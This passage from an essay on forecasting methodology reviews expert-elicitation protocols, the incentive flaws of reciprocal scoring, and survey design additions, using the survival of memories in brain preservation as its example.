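4. Question each expert separately, preferably face to face.
5. Show the experts their answers as a graph, let them revise, and ask for their reasons.
6. Combine the answers mathematically, and find out why the experts disagreed.

These steps are sensible, but there is little evidence that they make estimates more accurate. Bojke and colleagues compared 16 existing guidelines, none written for health-care decisions, and found hardly any experiments to support the recommendations. Where the guidelines agreed, Bojke and colleagues assumed that the shared advice was best practice. That is a reasonable way to write a protocol, but the guidelines could all be repeating the same untested advice.

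They also ran three experiments in which participants watched simulated patients and then gave estimates that the researchers could compare with the data. The estimates were about equally accurate whether participants named values for given probabilities or gave probabilities for fixed ranges. Participants who revised their estimates after seeing a summary of the group's answers were no more accurate than those who didn't.

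The remaining experiment is the most relevant to untested outcomes. Participants had to apply what they had learned to a population with a different success rate, and this didn't make their estimates noticeably worse. However, they only had to adjust for a different mixture of patients, which is much easier than judging a treatment that no patient has received. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, call the ability to apply knowledge to something entirely new "adaptive expertise". They don't know how to measure it, so researchers can't yet select experts for the skill most needed to judge an untested outcome.

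In practice, many researchers have improvised their methods. In *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018) reviewed 21 uses of structured elicitation, with panels of two to 23 experts. Two used the Sheffield framework, and only a few weighted experts by performance. Three sought a consensus without explaining why. In one pilot, the group agreed on impossible answers, giving a longer time for half of the patients to heal than for 70% of them to heal.

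A documented procedure is useful even without proof that it makes estimates more accurate, because another researcher can read the experts' reasons and see which of them depend on a fact that has since changed.

### Paying people to predict each other

Researchers can't pay forecasters for being right about an outcome in 2100. In 2021 Ezra Karger and his colleagues proposed an alternative called reciprocal scoring. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without talking to each other, and forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to the other group's median.

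If you believe the other group is skilled and trying to find the truth, your best guess of its median will usually be close to your own best estimate. You therefore have a reason to work hard on the question even though it may never resolve. If the two groups reach similar medians, the researchers also learn that the answer doesn't depend much on who was asked.

However, if both groups rely on the same bad reference class, they will give the same wrong answer and still earn the full payment. Worse, the method can penalize someone who notices the mistake and reports an honest estimate. In 2022, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to what AI later achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who privately thought the chance was 60%, but knew what superforecasters generally believed, would have earned the most by answering about 2%.

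Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each forecaster for two numbers, her own estimate and her prediction of the other group's median. A large gap between them would identify forecasters who think the other group has missed something, and the researchers could ask what it is. But payment would depend only on the prediction, so forecasters would have no financial reason to be careful or honest in their own estimates.

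### Designing a better survey

Cooke and colleagues recommend interviewing experts rather than sending questionnaires to large numbers of them to measure uncertainty, but interviewing 334 physicians for several hours each would be impractical. A few additions to an ordinary survey would at least expose some of its errors. The examples here are for brain preservation.

| Addition to the survey | Warning sign | Error it would reveal |
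|---|---|---|
| Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimate the chance that the information survives, and the others the chance that it is lost | The averages don't add up to 100% | A framing effect |
| Half give probabilities for fixed years, and the others name years for fixed probabilities | The medians don't fit on one curve | An effect of the answer format |
| Everyone estimates the chance that the information survives and the chance of a revival with memories intact | Someone gives the revival a higher chance | A contradiction |
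| Everyone gives a number and can also tick "I don't know" | The median changes when the analyst leaves out the people who ticked the box | Guesses that look like opinions |
| Everyone forecasts some milestones that will resolve within two years | The forecasts turn out badly | Mistaken beliefs about the technique or its rate of progress |

Randomly assigning respondents to different wordings of a question takes little extra effort and can show whether the wording affects their estimates. If the physicians' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 points, splitting all 334 respondents into two equal groups would have given an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. Both wordings must describe the same outcome, or the estimates could reasonably differ. If the wordings produce different estimates, the researchers should publish both sets, because the survey can't show which is more accurate.

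When researchers ask experts for the year by which an outcome will reach a given probability, they should include a "never" option. Someone who thinks there is only a 30% chance that revival will ever happen has no year to give for a 50% chance, and without that option she would have to invent one. Researchers should also check each person's answers for contradictions, not only the medians.

Discarding everyone who ticks "I don't know" would be a mistake, because they may be the most careful people in the survey, and the median would then reflect only those who feel confident. Publishing the median with and without them avoids having to decide which group to trust.

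Choosing milestones is the hardest part. A good milestone draws different forecasts from people with high and low long-range estimates, which most of the tournament's near-term questions about AI did not. For brain preservation, it might be whether anyone will show that the connections in a whole preserved human brain can be traced, or read a specific memory from a preserved animal's brain.

Milestones can also serve as seed questions, and Hanea and Nane consider predictions from the expert's own field to be the best kind. But they recommend at least 15, and a small field may not produce that many results in two years.

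The survey can also ask how each milestone would change the long-range estimate. Suppose a neuroscientist gives a 25% chance that preserved human brains keep their memories. She says she would raise this to 70% if someone read a memory from a preserved animal's brain by 2028, and lower it to 20% if nobody did. These answers are consistent only if she gives the milestone a 10% chance, because 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 20% = 25%. If she gives it 50%, her long-range estimate should be 45%, and the researchers can point out the inconsistency immediately instead of waiting until 2028.
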